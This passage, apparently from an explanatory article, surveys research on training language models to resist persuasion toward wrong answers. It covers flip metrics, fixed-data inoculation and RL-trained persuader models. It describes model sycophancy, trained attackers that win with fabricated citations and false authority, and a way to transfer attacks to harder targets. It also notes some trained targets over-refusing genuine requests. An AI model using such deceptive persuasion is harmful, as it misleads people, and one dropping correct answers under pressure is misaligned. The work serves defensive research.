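# Adversarial training of language models against automated persuaders

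## How models are argued out of correct answers, and the idea of training against a persuader

Adversarial training against automated persuaders is a proposed way to make a language model keep its correct answers when someone argues against them. One model answers questions while another writes arguments for wrong answers and gets better at it as training goes on. As an example of the weakness this is meant to address, suppose a user asks a chatbot which planet in the solar system has the shortest day, and it correctly answers Jupiter. The user replies that this figure is out of date because it was based on the cloud tops, and that in 2021 the Geneva Institute for Planetary Rotation, which does not exist, measured the cores and found Saturn turning faster. When the user asks again, the chatbot answers Saturn.

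The chatbot in this invented exchange is the *target*, the model that the training is meant to toughen. The *persuader* is a separate model that writes messages like the one about the institute. A *flip* is a change in the target's answer after it reads an argument. *Misleading persuasion* argues for a wrong answer to a target that holds the right one. *Corrective persuasion* argues for the right answer to a target that holds a wrong one, as would have happened if the chatbot had begun with Saturn and the message had argued for Jupiter. A target needs to withstand misleading persuasion while still responding to corrective persuasion. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on persuasion by and of AI systems, lists this balance among the field's open problems.

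Here, a model's *belief* is the answer it gives to a question. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *The Earth is Flat because* and concede that question-and-answer probing may miss anything deeper. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) likewise measures responses and holds that claims about facts stored inside the model require separate evidence. A stated answer also does not establish how a model will act, so *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) scores stated belief and behaviour separately.

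### Measuring a flip

In the basic procedure, the experimenter asks the target model a question and keeps it only if the model answers correctly. The experimenter then presents an argument against that answer, asks the question again in a separate prompt, and compares the two answers. Xu and colleagues ran this procedure on five models from 2023, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, using multiple-choice questions with a "don't know" option and up to four rounds of misinformation per question. After each round they asked the original question again, then deleted the repeated question and its answer from the chat history so that this check could not affect the next round.

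Experimenters ask for the target's answer separately from its reply to the persuader, but they keep the conversation in context. A model's weights do not change while it chats, so in an empty window the target would give its old answer. The separate question is needed because the reply and the answer can differ. Xu and colleagues found that ChatGPT went along with the misinformation in its reply but then still picked the correct option in between a quarter and nearly half of the conversations, depending on the question set. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) guards against the reverse case, where a model rejects the argument in words but its answer shifts anyway. It requires a bare yes or no after every round and reads the result from the probabilities the model assigns to its first word. Judging by the reply alone would count too many flips in the first case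 and too few in the second.

Some tests do not separate the argument from the question. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, puts both in a single prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether the target has changed its answer or is only going along with the prompt's premise. Cai used a language model to sort the successful attempts, and it classed 15 to 21 percent of them as compliance, such as replies that begin "in this hypothetical scenario". The judge still seems too lenient about what counts as real persuasion, since it gave that label to a success whose prompt had redefined the categories so that Christian worship would fall under Islam. The experiment covers 50 questions and one model, DeepSeek-Chat.

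Cai also has the target start every attempt with a blank memory, while the persuader keeps its notes on what failed. Cai does this because an early refusal in a shared conversation may make later refusals more likely. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, and a tester could mistake that consistency for resistance. The explanation is plausible, but Cai did not test a target that kept its memory, so the size of the effect is unknown.

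Then there is the counting. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, have a model write an argument for a wrong option in one session and present it in a fresh one, and define the answer flip rate as a conditional probability:

$$\Pr[\text{final answer} \neq a \mid \text{first answer} = a],$$

where $a$ is the correct answer. (Across seven models the rate ran from 17.5 to 97.3 percent.) Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, count something narrower, the *persuasion success rate*: the share of attempts in which the target ends on the very answer the persuader argued for. Resistance is one minus that share. A chatbot that hears the case for Saturn and switches to Mars has flipped, but the persuader has not succeeded, and under Ju and colleagues' definition the target even gets credit for resisting.

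Papers also use different denominators to calculate robustness. Xu and colleagues divide the number of flips by the number of questions the model first answered correctly. The formula that Huang and colleagues give divides by all questions, so a model that first answered few correctly looks more robust than it is, because it has few correct answers to abandon. Robustness percentages from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same denominator.

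### A persuader that answers back

Many of these tests use arguments prepared in advance, which stay the same however the target replies. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early automated test in which the persuader responds to the target. The target first states its view of a claim and rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader must then argue for the claim, regardless of its own view. The two models take turns, and the target gives a new rating each time, until the target reaches 5 or the persuader reaches its message limit, which is one in the short version and four in the long one. The target then gives its final opinion in response to a last prompt.

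The score is the target's change in agreement divided by the largest change possible in that direction. A target that moves from 2 to 4 has moved two of a possible three points, which gives 0.67. A target that moves from 2 to 1 has moved the only point possible in the other direction, which gives −1. A model's average score as persuader measures its effectiveness, and its average score as target measures its susceptibility. The claims were 961 matters of opinion and 817 false answers from TruthfulQA, a question set built around common misconceptions.

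In tests of models mostly from 2024, longer conversations moved targets further than a single message did, and most of the movement came with the persuader's first two messages. On the false claims, agreement then dropped at the final question. Bozdag and colleagues attribute this to stronger targets having persuaded weaker persuaders to change position, so that the targets were reporting agreement with arguments that no longer supported the claim. Their ratings fell once the last prompt reminded them what the claim was. As a check, the researchers also gave targets a multiple-choice question after the false-claim conversations. In 64 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model, the target both declared support for the claim and chose the false option.

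Models can also change their answers without being persuaded, and a very inconsistent model will seem to change its mind under any treatment. When Bozdag and colleagues asked five target models for the same opinion ratings five times with no argument in between, Llama-3.1-8B's most common rating matched its recorded opening position only 16 percent of the time, compared with 57 to 75 percent for the other four.

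Nothing learns in this test. Both models leave the conversation with the weights they brought to it.

### Adversarial training as a search inside a search

Adversarial training adds the learning. In general it nests one optimization inside another. An inner search looks for the input that does the model most damage, and an outer update changes the model's weights so that this input does less. Then the search starts again on the changed model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down for image classifiers as a single min-max problem. With a persuader's message in the place of their altered image, it becomes

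$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\Big[\max_{m \in M(q)} L(\theta;\, q, m, a)\Big].$$

$\theta$ is the target's weights, $q$ is a question, $a$ is its correct answer, $m$ is a message from the set $M(q)$ of messages the persuader may send, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the target's answer gets worse. The goal is to find the weights that minimize the average loss when every question comes with the most damaging message allowed. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the questions are those the target can answer unaided, the average of the bracketed term is the flip rate under the worst possible argument.

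The formula is harder to apply to arguments than to images. For images, the allowed set contains pixel changes up to a fixed size, small enough that a person sees the same picture. Arguments have no such natural limit, so whoever designs the training has to decide whether $M(q)$ includes, for example, fabricated citations, threats, or instructions to play a role. The objective also has to include both misleading and corrective messages. If every message is misleading, a target can reach a low loss by ignoring all of them, and corrective persuasion then fails too.

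The inner search is the harder problem. Pixels are numbers, so an attacker can follow the slope of the loss and nudge each one in the direction that hurts. Mądry and colleagues restarted that procedure 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggested (they do not claim proof) that no far worse alteration was hiding nearby. This matters because the appeal of the formula is its guarantee: if the loss is low at the true maximum, no allowed attack works. Nobody can nudge a sentence the way one nudges a pixel. So a second language model takes over the search, and the problem turns into

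$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\,\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid q)}\big[L(\theta;\, q, m, a)\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the persuader's weights and $\pi_\phi$ for the distribution of messages it writes. For a perfect persuader, able to find the worst message for every question, the two expressions have the same value. A real persuader finds some damaging messages and misses others, and the guarantee shrinks to cover the ones it finds.

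### History

The two-model version of the idea goes back to *Generative Adversarial Nets*, in which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network to imitate real data and a second to tell the imitations from the originals. Each improved against the other in what they called a minimax game. Their aim was a good imitator, whereas the aim of training against a persuader is to improve the model under attack. Mądry and colleagues had that second aim when they trained image classifiers to withstand attacks. Their best classifier of handwritten digits stayed above 89 percent accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, but their classifier for small colour photographs managed only 46 percent. Language models became the attackers in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). "Red teaming" is the practice of attacking one's own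 system to find its faults. One model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters replied, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 of them. When Perez and colleagues trained the questioner to provoke more offensive replies, its success rate rose from 3.7 percent to over 40 percent, but 78 percent of its questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The chatbot itself was not trained on the attacks in these experiments.

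### Two kinds of training

Experiments in this field mostly change a model's weights in one of two ways. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring outputs a little more likely next time. This requires no examples of good outputs. But the model learns whatever raises the reward, as the "invisible" questions show, so experimenters usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used this method to train a small persuader, Llama-3.2-3B, against a larger Llama model. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 persuader, which made four attempts at each scenario against a 14-billion-parameter model with frozen weights. Only the persuader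 learns in these two experiments, so each covers half of the adversarial training loop.

*Preference optimization* uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and trains the model to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. It can train either the persuader or the target. For the persuader, Ju and colleagues paired messages that had changed a listener's answer with messages on the same fact that had failed. They discarded any fact that lacked one or the other, so a listener that always or never gives in yields no pairs. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, applied the method to the target, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote the better replies, which refuted misleading appeals and accepted corrective ones, and the Llama model's original replies served as the worse ones. Pairs are easier to work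 with than a live reward, but they reflect how the two models behaved when the pairs were collected, so researchers have to collect new ones if the opponent changes.

### The loop

Put together, one round of training against a persuader runs as follows.

1. The persuader receives a question and an answer to argue for, usually a wrong one, and writes a message.
2. The target, which has already answered the question once, reads the message and answers again in a separate prompt.
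3. A scoring rule compares the new answer with the correct one. The persuader earns its reward when the target ends on the answer it argued for, the target when it ends on the correct one.
4. Reinforcement learning or preference optimization updates both models, and the next round begins with a persuader that has adapted to the target's latest habits.

If the persuader is not updated in the fourth step and every round reuses the messages from the first, the procedure is ordinary training on a fixed collection of arguments.

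## Training on fixed sets of challenges and arguments

A developer can train a target model on a fixed set of challenges, without a persuader that learns. The developer takes questions with known answers, writes or generates a challenge to each right answer, pairs each challenge with a reply that sticks to that answer, and fine-tunes the target on the pairs. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning makes the target more likely to produce the prepared reply, word by word.

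### Inoculation in people and in models

The idea has a precedent in psychology. In experiments from the early 1960s, William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis found that people were better at resisting an attack on their beliefs if they had already seen a weakened version of it with a refutation. McGuire called this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine.

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, apply the vaccine analogy to language models and call the result "model immunization". They took 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had debunked, labeled each as false, and added a correction. They mixed these with 30,609 ordinary question-and-answer pairs, so that 5 percent of the training examples were "doses". They trained four open models from 2023 and 2024 with up to 8 billion parameters. After training, the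 models rejected an average of 76.0 percent of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8 percent, and their scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed. Increasing the share of doses from 5 to 20 percent raised one model's rejection rate by only six more points and lowered its general-knowledge score by almost three.

Raza and colleagues argue that misinformation has recurring patterns, such as invented citations and questions that assume something false, and that a model can learn to reject these patterns as well as particular claims. To test this, they trained a model only on health claims. It rejected 84.2 percent of new health claims, 68.5 percent of science claims and 61.8 percent of political claims. They call this partial transfer, which seems fair, although they don't report the untrained model's rejection rate for each subject.

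All 200 claims in the rejection test are false, however, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The general-knowledge test would expose a model that had stopped answering questions sensibly, but not one that rejects true claims that sound like false ones. Raza and colleagues list this kind of over-refusal as a risk. The rejection test also ends once the model has answered, so nobody argues with the model about its answer.

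Immunization terms also describe a different technique, "inoculation prompting", in which developers explicitly ask a model to misbehave in controlled settings during training. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* quotes the psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, who recommend it.

### Four hundred arguments and one template

In January 2026, Huang and colleagues tested the fixed-data method directly on beliefs. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a post is hateful. GPT-4o argued for the wrong answers and was allowed to make up facts. Its messages appealed to logic, a source's credibility or emotion, or simply repeated the false claim. Variations added another tactic, such as politer wording, statistics, or a system prompt that gave the target low self-esteem. Each conversation lasted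 up to four rounds.

Across six models, this produced 9,497 cases in which a model answered correctly and then flipped. Huang and colleagues sampled 500 of each model's own failures, trained the model on 400 and tested it on the other 100, with no question in both sets. For comparison, they instructed the untrained model, in a system prompt, to maintain correct answers when someone argues against them. The table shows robustness, the percentage of cases without a flip.

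| Target | No intervention | Instruction only | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

(The first column is not zero, even though every case comes from a failure, because each model had failed only under some of the tactics and withstood others.)

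GPT-4o-mini reached a near-perfect score, but the instruction alone accounted for 35 of its 38 points of improvement, and for 36 of Mistral-7B's 44. The larger Llama model gained 26 points from the instruction and less than one from fine-tuning, although the training data consisted of that model's own failures. Huang and colleagues suggest that the results vary because of differences in the models' earlier training, in their architecture, or in how much a model can learn from 400 examples, but they did not test these explanations. The comparison between models also mixes two training methods, since they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service and the other five models by training a small set of added weights.

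The results behind these averages differ by subject. For both Qwen models and the smaller Llama, fine-tuning beat the instruction only on the hate-speech questions, and the instruction did better on general and medical facts. The hate-speech questions have the least secure answers. Huang and colleagues describe the "correct" answer there as a strong initial stance, not an objective truth. The result for Qwen2.5-72B needs further caution because they tested the fine-tuned version only on the plain arguments, without the added tactics.

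Robustness also depended on how the question was asked. When fine-tuned Mistral-7B had to state its confidence along with its answer, it resisted persuasion in only 51.2 percent of cases, compared with 71.1 percent with the instruction. It also answered only 79.1 percent of the questions correctly before any attempt to persuade it.

In one example used to train the targets, the question is whether cradle cap, a scaly rash on a baby's scalp, can make hair fall out. The correct answer in the data is yes. The opposing message is an emotional appeal to imagine the relief of knowing that the baby's hair is safe. The prepared reply is yes, followed by statements that the argument "relies on general emotional framing" and that rhetoric does not change the facts, and then yes again. It contains no information about cradle cap or hair loss.

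Every reply in the set follows this template, with gaps for the correct answer, the name of a tactic and a description of it. The cradle cap message came from the plain condition, so its reply names the tactic as "no special persuasive tactics" but still dismisses the message as rhetoric.

Since the argument is wrong in all 400 examples, a target can do well by repeating its answer and calling whatever it has just read rhetoric. The template's name for a message with figures in it is "statistics manipulation", and a sound statistical argument from a user who was right would fit that name equally well. Huang and colleagues tested only misleading persuasion, so their scores cannot separate a target that recognizes bad arguments from one that has stopped listening. (Tan and colleagues mixed corrective arguments into their training data to avoid this.)

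### Replies that give reasons

Fixed data can also include replies that explain why a challenge is wrong. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained targets on such replies in *Sycophancy under Pressure*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user whether or not the user is right. Their method, Pressure-Tune, starts from multiple-choice science questions. Each dialogue shows a correct answer, then a simulated user objects, for example with "I believe it should be A", where A is a random wrong option. A stronger model, which has the correct answer in its prompt, writes the reply. In one example, the question is which evidence best shows that two substances are different types of matter, and the user insists on a difference in temperature. The stronger model replies that two samples of water can have different temperatures and still be the same substance.

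Zhang and colleagues made 11,190 of these dialogues and fine-tuned small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on them. They then ran two tests on new questions from the same collection. In one, the user objected after the target had answered, as in the training data. In the other, the question already included the user's opinion, as in "I am a geographer, and I believe the answer is B". The figures are the percentage of cases in which the target resisted the suggestion.

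| Target | Objection after the answer, before and after training | Opinion inside the question, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7 → 60.3 | 26.3 → 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 → 82.9 | 7.2 → 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.6 → 85.3 | 70.9 → 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 → 54.6 | 58.1 → 73.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 → 95.7 | 74.2 → 78.3 |

The gains are large when the test resembles the training data. Most of them shrink when the same kind of pressure is in the question itself, to seven points for Llama-3-8B and three for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, but its accuracy on unchallenged questions also fell the most, from 80.3 to 76.8 percent. Most of the other models stayed within about a point of their original accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also report gains on a harder set of science questions, so the training carries over to new subject matter more readily than to a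 new way of applying pressure.

Accuracy must also be measured, because a badly damaged model can look resistant. An earlier method that tunes only selected parts of the network brought Llama-3-8B to 62.8 percent resistance in the same comparison, slightly above Pressure-Tune, but cut the model's accuracy on unchallenged questions from 79.3 to 34.0 percent.

Zhang and colleagues write that their models remain responsive to valid feedback, but their measures do not test this. When a target's first answer was wrong, the simulated user always proposed a different wrong answer, so a target that refused every suggestion would score 100 percent. The replies contain reasons, but the challenges only state the user's preference, so the results are evidence about social pressure more than about persuasion by argument.

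### Fixed prompts with a divided reward

Training can also fix the challenges and leave the replies open. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, using reinforcement learning on models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion. Each group has one question, an opinion that the user asserts, and two bodies of evidence, one for the opinion and one against it. In one group, the question is whether governments should adopt a universal basic income, and the user is always in favour. The user is a student in the mildest version, an experienced economist in the next, and a Nobel laureate in the strongest. Each of the three levels of authority is paired with each body of evidence, which makes six prompts per group.

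For each prompt the target writes four replies, and the training favours those with above-average rewards. The reward compares each reply $y$ with $b$, an answer to the same question and evidence that a model gave earlier, without pressure. A small separate model estimates the probability that one text implies another, $p_{\text{ent}}$, or contradicts it, $p_{\text{con}}$. With $o$ as the user's opinion, the parts are:

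- **Pressure resistance**, $R_p = 1 - p_{\text{con}}(b, y)$, which is high when the reply does not contradict the unpressured answer.
- **Context fidelity**, $R_c = p_{\text{ent}}(b, y)$, which is high when the reply takes the position that the evidence supports.
- **Position consistency**, $R_{\text{pos}} = p_{\text{ent}}(b, y) - p_{\text{con}}(b, y)$, which counts only when the evidence goes against the user, and which gives a vague reply nothing.
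- **Generic agreement**, $R_g$, which is $p_{\text{ent}}(o, y)$ plus 1 if the reply hedges.
- **Factual correctness**, $R_q = p_{\text{ent}}(b, y)$, which applies only to mathematics and physics.

On factual questions the total is

$$R = \alpha R_q + \beta R_c + \gamma R_p + \varepsilon R_{\text{pos}} - \delta R_g,$$

where the Greek letters are fixed weights. On the other questions $R_q$ drops out and its weight moves to $R_p$.

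This design discourages stubbornness better than a template does. The unpressured answer changes with the evidence, so a target that always keeps the same position loses reward on half the prompts. Two details of the reward don't quite match its description. Factual correctness and context fidelity have the same formula, so on factual questions they act as a single part with a larger weight. The agreement penalty applies whichever way the evidence points, so a target loses some reward for agreeing with a user who is right, even if the other parts of the reward outweigh the penalty.

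Mohsin and colleagues removed the parts one at a time while training Llama-3.1-8B. Removing pressure resistance increased how far answers drifted as the user's authority rose, from 0.031 to 0.155 on their measure, but changed the other measures little. Removing the agreement penalty raised the score for hedging and agreement from zero to 0.287. The parts therefore seem to control partly separate behaviors.

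The overall gain on this kind of prompt was small because the models already kept their positions in most cases. Averaged over seven models, the share of answers that kept their position under pressure rose from 96.1 to 97.2 percent on factual questions and from 94.2 to 96.6 percent on opinions. Mohsin and colleagues found that a supervised warm-up using only unpressured examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's drift under pressure from 0.030 to 0.143, and that reinforcement learning then brought it back to 0.031.

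Training models to resist claims of authority also made them more resistant to some related kinds of pressure that the training did not contain. When a user suggested a wrong answer as part of a factual question, all five models in this test followed the suggestion less often, by 16 to 17 percentage points, though they still followed it 53 to 64 percent of the time. Asking "Are you sure?" had rarely changed these models' answers before the training, which reduced its effect by at most four points. Appeals to the user's emotional investment in an opinion worked as well as before. The models also did not improve on prompts where a good reply has to question how the user has framed a problem or the moral assumption behind it. During training, the models had the evidence in front of them, which is easier than defending an answer from memory.

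### Attacks from other sources

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of fixed training data that helps against messages by other authors. The experiment measures actions instead of answers. The target is an assistant with simulated tools for submitting a form, sending a payment, sharing a message and adding a calendar event. It reads a notice, and a user then asks it to do what the notice says. One false notice announces that a university is closing and that students must reapply for financial aid by five o'clock that day.

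The training set had 249 false notices written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The correct reply to each was to use no tool and add one fixed sentence saying that the message showed signs of being false or a scam. Another 249 notices were genuine, and the correct reply was to carry out the request, so a target that refused everything would fail on these. The test used 204 real attacks from fact-checking archives and a collection of fraudulent text messages, none of them from the models that wrote the training notices.

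Before the request, Kanaan and colleagues usually asked the target how credible the notice was. In this setup, Llama-3.1-8B carried out 77.5 percent of the harmful requests before training and 27.3 percent after it. Gemma-2-9B's rate fell from 86.8 to 15.5 percent. After training, Llama still completed 96.6 percent of genuine requests, but Gemma completed only 83.9 percent, so Gemma's caution extended to some genuine requests. Control models that practiced using tools only on genuine requests became more compliant, carrying out more than 97 percent of the harmful ones.

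The protection was weaker without the credibility question. Llama carried out 70.9 percent of the harmful requests, and its three training runs varied so much that its advantage over the control group might be due to chance. Gemma carried out 43.8 percent. The training examples had contained no credibility question, so a departure from the training format does not explain the weaker protection. Asking the question reduces harmful actions in untrained models too, and much of Llama's apparent resistance depended on it.

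Kanaan and colleagues also tried inoculation without training, on five models and a separate set of 196 false notices. They put a warning, an example of a misleading message and a refutation into the prompt. The example and its refutation serve as the weakened dose that gives inoculation theory its name. This prompt did no better than the warning alone on any of the five models, and it did worse on Llama-3.1-8B. In a smaller study by the same group, a hand-written example beat the warning on one model out of three.

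### Advantages of fixed data

Training on fixed data takes few resources because the developer obtains the challenges only once, and a few hundred can be enough to produce a measurable change. Zhang and colleagues trained on a single machine with eight processors.

A fixed set also makes experiments easy to repeat and interpret. Raza and colleagues could vary the dose while keeping the claims the same, and Kanaan and colleagues could give a control group everything except the false notices. When the persuader learns, two training runs use different arguments, so it is harder to tell what caused a difference in their results. People can inspect a fixed set before training and remove any "correct" answer that is wrong. After a later update to the model, they can use the same set to check that old weaknesses have not returned.

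Training is usually steadier as well, because the task does not change while the target learns. This advantage applies mainly to supervised training. Even with fixed prompts, an early reinforcement learning run by Mohsin and colleagues collapsed into short, evasive replies, and they had to add the warm-up and a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### When one generator writes both sets

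In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the test arguments as well as the training arguments, from the same instructions and in the same styles. Only the questions were new. In the notation of the earlier formulas, training on such data looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\,\mathbb{E}_{m \sim G(\cdot \mid q)}\big[L(\theta;\, q, m, a)\big],$$

where $G$ is the fixed generator that writes the messages. The search for the most damaging message has gone, and an average over whatever $G$ tends to write has taken its place. Testing on new questions with the same $G$ estimates the same average. GPT-4o-mini's 98.6 percent therefore shows that it withstands GPT-4o's usual arguments on questions it did not train on. It does not show that the model would withstand arguments that someone had written to beat it after the training.

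A target that is rarely persuaded on average can still have a weakness that a determined persuader would find. If each message has an independent 1.4 percent chance of flipping the target's answer, a persuader that sends 50 messages, each in a new conversation, succeeds at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the flips may all occur on a few questions, so this calculation only illustrates the gap between an average argument and the best of many. A persuader that learns from each failed attempt can also switch to arguments that $G$ rarely writes. If the target dismisses emotional appeals, the persuader might send a calculation with one false step.

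The results of Kanaan and colleagues are more convincing because messages from another source provide a stronger test. But the people who wrote those fraudulent texts knew nothing about the trained models, and Kanaan and colleagues leave attacks that adapt to the defence for future work. The other experiments with fixed data share this limit. Finding out what still works against a trained target requires searching for new messages while the target responds, and a persuader can do that search automatically.

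## Training the persuader

A persuader usually starts as an ordinary chat model instructed to argue for a given answer, and training then makes it more persuasive. Researchers have mostly trained the persuader alone, keeping the target model's weights fixed.

### One training step

Suppose the target is asked which planet has the shortest day. It correctly answers Jupiter, so the question qualifies for training. The persuader then writes 16 separate messages arguing for Saturn. One might cite invented measurements, another might claim to come from an astronomer, and a third might contain a faulty calculation. The target reads each message in its own conversation and answers the question again. A message earns a reward of 1 if the target changes its answer to Saturn and 0 otherwise.

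A raw reward is hard to interpret, because some questions are easy to win and others are nearly hopeless. A common solution is to compare each message with the others in its group. Shao and colleagues published this method in 2024, in work on mathematical reasoning, under the name *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The *advantage* of message $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

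where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 messages succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success then has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure has $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. Rare successes count for more. If only one message had worked, its advantage would have been +3.87.

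The update then adjusts the persuader's probabilities. Let $w$ be the new probability of a token (a word or part of one) divided by its probability before the update. For each token in message $i$, the training increases

$$\min\big(w A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(w, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big).$$

The clip function keeps $w$ within a narrow range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a token from a successful message has become 20 percent more likely, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective. This limits how much one lucky group can change the persuader.

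Every token in a message has the same advantage, so if a message with a polite greeting and a fabricated citation succeeds, training makes both more likely. Over many groups, the greeting should appear in failures about as often as in successes, so its effect should cancel out, while training keeps reinforcing the citation if it helps.

When all 16 messages succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the persuader learns nothing from the group. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* calls this a "dead group". In a training run that rewarded only the outcome, with four attempts per scenario, dead groups made up 21 percent of all groups and reached about 35 percent late in training, as the outcomes became more alike. Larger groups are less likely to be dead. If each attempt has a 25 percent chance of success, a group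 of four has identical outcomes about 32 percent of the time and a group of 16 about 1 percent.

### From 24 to over 93 percent

*Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues, August 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a persuader to talk a target model out of correct factual answers. Hakkani-Tür, one of the paper's authors, describes the experiment in the keynote *Towards Safe and Self-Evolving Conversational Agents* (2026). The target correctly answers a multiple-choice question, and the persuader has one message to move it to a designated wrong option. Training raised the persuader's success rate from about 24 percent to over 93 percent against the target it trained on, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

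The skill carried over to models that had no part in the training. After training, the persuader succeeded in 83 percent of attempts against Qwen-14B (a gain of 61 points), 79 percent against Llama-3.1-8B (a gain of 72) and 25 percent against GPT-4o-mini (a gain of 24), which it had almost never persuaded before. Success also rose by 46 points against a model already made more resistant to persuasion, and the gains extended to subjects that the training questions did not cover.

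Hakkani-Tür argues that alignment training holds back a persuader that is only prompted, and that earlier estimates of how easily models can be persuaded are therefore lower bounds. The jump from 24 to over 93 percent supports this, at least for the training target. It also suggests that the prompted GPT-4o in Huang and colleagues' experiment was a weaker opponent than training could have produced.

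Training directly against GPT-4o-mini failed because the persuader succeeded in only about 0.5 percent of attempts, which left almost no successes to learn from. If that rate held for every question, about 92 percent of groups of 16 attempts would contain no successes. The researchers instead started with the persuader trained against the open Qwen model. It already succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 25 percent of the time, and at that rate only about 1 percent of groups would contain no successes. One pass through the training data against GPT-4o-mini then raised its success rate to 38 percent. So a model that seems safe because direct training against it fails may still be vulnerable to a persuader first trained against an easier model.

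The trained persuaders came to rely on fabricated citations, false authority and confident misstatement, a loss of variety that is common in trained attackers. The format probably favours these tactics, since a target that answers from memory after one message can neither look up a citation nor ask for the page. The results are therefore weaker evidence about longer exchanges, or about targets with a search tool. Hakkani-Tür describes training only for the persuader, and includes agents that can keep to what they know under persuasive pressure in a list of what is still missing.

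### Rewarding partial movement

With a reward of 0 or 1, a message that makes the target doubt its position scores no better than one the target dismisses. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) uses a graded reward instead. Its persuaders are small Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion parameters. The topics are controversies from Reddit's Change My View forum, so they are matters of opinion and the target has no correct answer to abandon. The target's prompt makes it start out opposed to the persuader's position.

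After each exchange, the target rates its agreement with the claim $Q$ and with the opposite claim $\neg Q$, each from 0 to 4. It rates both because language models sometimes agree with a statement and its negation. The two ratings combine into a score between 0 and 1,

$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s(Q) - s(\neg Q)}{8},$$

and a message that raises the score from $S$ to $S'$ earns

$$r = \frac{S' - S}{1 - S}.$$

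If the score falls, the denominator is $S$. A target that rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 has a score of 0.25. If a message brings both ratings to 2, the score rises to 0.5 and the reward is one third. An equal rise from 0.75 to 1 gives the full reward of 1. The persuader therefore gets a large reward for fully convincing a target that is nearly convinced.

Two additions give the persuader information about its target. Before arguing, the persuader lists objections the target might hold. A small classifier then predicts from the conversation how strongly the target agrees with three of them. In one example, the persuader argues against the office of US vice president. Its prompt includes the prediction that the target strongly agrees that the vice president must be ready to take over but is undecided about the value of the tie-breaking vote in the Senate, which makes the second objection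 easier to attack.

The total reward also includes mild penalties for length and for repetition, which Han and colleagues measure by eight-token sequences that reappear from earlier turns. A message that repeats 30 percent of its text loses 0.02. A version trained with the same penalties but without the added information repeated itself more as training went on, so the greater variety of ToMAP's arguments seems to come from the objections.

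The table gives the average rise in the target's agreement, in percentage points, over three collections of topics. Only Qwen2.5-7B took part in training.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning only | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
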